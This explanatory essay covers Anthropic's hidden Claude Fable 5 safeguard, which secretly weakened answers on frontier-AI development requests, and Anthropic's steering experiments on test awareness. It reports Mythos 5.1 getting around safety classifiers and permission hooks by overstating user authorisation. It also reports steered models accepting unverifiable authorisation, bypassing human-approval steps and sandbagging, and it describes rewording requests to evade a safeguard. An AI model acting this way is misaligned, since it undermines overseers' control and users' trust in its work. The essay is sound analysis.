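On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable publicly available model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, plus extra safeguards. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train other models on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice.

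Another safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips. Anthropic has since rewritten its description of this safeguard, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original in full and notes that the launch announcement omitted the safeguard. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but the safeguard would weaken its answers without notifying the user, by methods "such as" steering vectors, prompt modification or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

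Suppose a user asks for help with software that splits a training run across thousands of chips. Prompt modification could add a hidden instruction to give only general advice. A steering vector would shift the model's activations while it writes the answer. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning produces a small set of extra weights, which the system running the model could load only for flagged requests.

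The words "such as" allow for other methods, and Anthropic did not specify which method it used on which requests. In the revised card, it writes only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe any of these methods. The episode shows that Anthropic was prepared to use steering vectors on some of its customers' requests, but it does not show that a vector ever changed an answer.

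Some news reports wrongly describe the first version as quietly sending requests to a weaker model, which the original passage ruled out. They include Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

### The protest and the reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the protest began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own frontier research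 while holding others back, so the frontier would still advance and power would become less equal.

Anthropic apologised on 10 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told reporters, and it promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week. It revised the system card on 11 June but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, calls Anthropic's reasons for not helping rivals build frontier models fully legitimate, even if they were partly commercial, and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake.

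### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic imposed the restriction mainly because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, though the company was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also affects people who ignore the terms. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

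None of this requires secrecy. Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy, which Willison reproduces, is that people can probe a visible safeguard. If a notice appears whenever a classifier flags a request, an attacker can reword the request until the notice disappears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this search. A classifier that can withstand it takes longer to build and will flag more harmless requests as a precaution. Anthropic wanted to launch quickly with few false alarms, so it hid the safeguard and aimed it more narrowly.

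A small calculation shows how much the secrecy could help. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes 80% of some kind of task and the safeguard lowers this to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, an attacker would need roughly

n = 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

attempts with the safeguard and another 290 without it, where 7.84 follows from the two chosen percentages. With a visible notice, one attempt is enough.

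But an engineer whose harmless request had set off the classifier would need just as many attempts, and would have no reason to start counting. This is the best argument against hiding the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, and that they improved partly because users saw the notices and complained. Without notices, users would not know to complain, and the safeguard could grow in scope without outsiders noticing. If answers got worse, users could not tell whether the cause was a wider safeguard or an ordinary fault.

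Even if the 0.03% estimate was right, most of the flagged requests could have been harmless. For example, if one request in 10,000 concerned frontier development, and the classifier flagged all of those plus two harmless requests in every 10,000, it would flag 0.03% of traffic and be wrong two times out of three. Anthropic said there would be very few false positives, but outsiders could not check this.

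Such mistakes were likely in AI safety research, because training a model to be safer uses much the same code as training it to be more capable. The post's author asked friends in the field whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. A safeguard aimed at 0.03% of traffic can therefore reduce trust in the company among many people whose requests it never affects.

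Readers of the post disagreed about whether secrecy would have worked. One argued that a government's engineers would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them like refusals. Another replied that someone who has never seen Fable 5's best work on a subject may not recognise a worse version of it. The post also asks why, if secrecy is more secure, Anthropic did not use it for hacking requests, where a model could pretend to search for vulnerabilities and report none. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the launch date was a major factor in the choice.

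### Steering against the user

Most steering in earlier research was meant to make a model do what its developer or user wanted. Activation capping, for instance, pulls a model back towards its role as a helpful assistant. The Fable 5 safeguard put Anthropic's directive above the user's request. Companies routinely do this, for example when their models refuse to help with a weapon. But users who are refused know to look elsewhere, while those given a weakened answer may mistake it for an honest attempt and build on it.

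*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares this to sandbagging, the term safety researchers use for a model deliberately performing below its ability. Researchers usually worry that a model will do this on its own, but here the developer would have caused it.

Steering was also a doubtful way to enforce the restriction. It does not guarantee that the model will fail to help, and Anthropic published no figures on how much worse the answers became. Anthropic expected hardly any other change in behaviour, but its own 2024 study of 29 features had found side effects that were hard to predict. According to the revised card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The launched version did not increase the signs of distress, which is somewhat reassuring but does not show whether the model's other abilities were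 unaffected.

### The visible switch as a constraint

The replacement works differently in Anthropic's apps and in its API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs. In the apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user sees which model answered. In the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can write code to retry with another model or have Anthropic retry automatically.

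Once a classifier flags a request, code prevents Fable 5 from answering it, which is a hard constraint. But the classifier's decision is probabilistic, as with a hook that asks a model to decide, so it will miss some requests it should flag and flag others by mistake.

Users can also estimate what they lose from both models' published scores. Fable 5 solved 80% of the difficult software problems in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, Fable 5 scored 29.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4. These tests do not measure frontier model development, but people outside Anthropic had less information than this about the hidden safeguard.

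Anthropic warned Goldman that users of the visible version might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. One reader of the post had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good, and the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

Switching models also has side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports slightly worse behaviour on several measures when fallback was on, because the fallback model is less well aligned. Agents can also try to get around a barrier they can see. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

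In the same card, Anthropic describes only two outcomes when a classifier is triggered. Either a less capable model takes over, or a hard block ends the conversation. Anthropic tested switching to Claude Opus 5 for blocked requests about AI research. It therefore seems to have kept the visible approach, at least for this kind of request.

### How much users should be told

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in the system card in June, but it didn't tell users whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer. For some kinds of steering, a general notice is probably enough. If the email assistant runs with a courtesy vector, every reply is steered the same way, and the office worker can see the tone before sending anything.

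Notifying users on each request matters more when steering is conditional and lowers the quality of the work. Suppose a company steered its assistant to write weaker emails whenever the user was negotiating with one of the company's partners. A sentence in the terms of service would not help the user decide which drafts to trust.

Some options fall between full secrecy and a notice that attackers can exploit. When the post's author asked Fable 5 about the policy, the model's answer included proposals for firm limits on scope, independent audits of what the interventions target, and notices for verified legitimate users. The model had searched the web first, so it may have been repeating critics' arguments, but the proposals are sensible. An auditor could measure false positives without publishing a signal for attackers to test against. But users would have to trust the auditor, and an individual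 engineer still would not know which answers to redo.

### Steering as a test instrument

Anthropic also used steering in its own tests and reported the results in the June system card. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To measure this effect, researchers can weaken the model's internal signs that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

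They first looked at grader awareness, the model's representation that something will score its work. This part of the research used a different version of Mythos 5, so the results may not carry over to the final one. To detect grader awareness, they used a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at a token in words, sometimes with invented details. In some coding tasks used for training, these descriptions often mentioned a grader when the model's own text did not. Sparse autoencoders did not detect this awareness, perhaps because the concept is too complex for a single feature.

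The team then made steering vectors from contrasting prompts. One prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:", and the others added that the assistant would be graded or was exploiting its grader. Steering against grader awareness at every layer made the model less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it had followed the instructions. Its training reward also fell, so graders had apparently been rewarding these habits. The solutions seemed to change little, though the team did not measure this.

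Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of real use inside the company. However, rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced the habits, while grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training tasks must contribute.

The second set of experiments concerned evaluation awareness, the model's sense that its safety is being tested. Researchers steered Mythos 5 against three related directions in 200 simulated scenarios, chosen because its output in them often mentioned that it might be in a test. They also tried five control vectors with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. They kept the steering weak enough that text quality hardly changed.

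The clearest result came from a vector based on descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching. Steering against it made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that it could not verify and in bypassing steps that required human approval. Efforts to gain power or preserve itself stayed rare. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning mentioned a problem with an action but the model went ahead anyway, so awareness of a test may affect whether it acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

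The control vectors weaken this conclusion because some of them affected misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come from any disturbance to the model's activations. The controls did not consistently reduce talk of being tested, which makes that part of the result more convincing. Anthropic also acknowledges that its vectors may change other traits. Outside researchers had found that one of them may make a model friendlier and more conversational.

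Even so, a developer should not assume that an assistant that always asks for approval in tests will do so at work.
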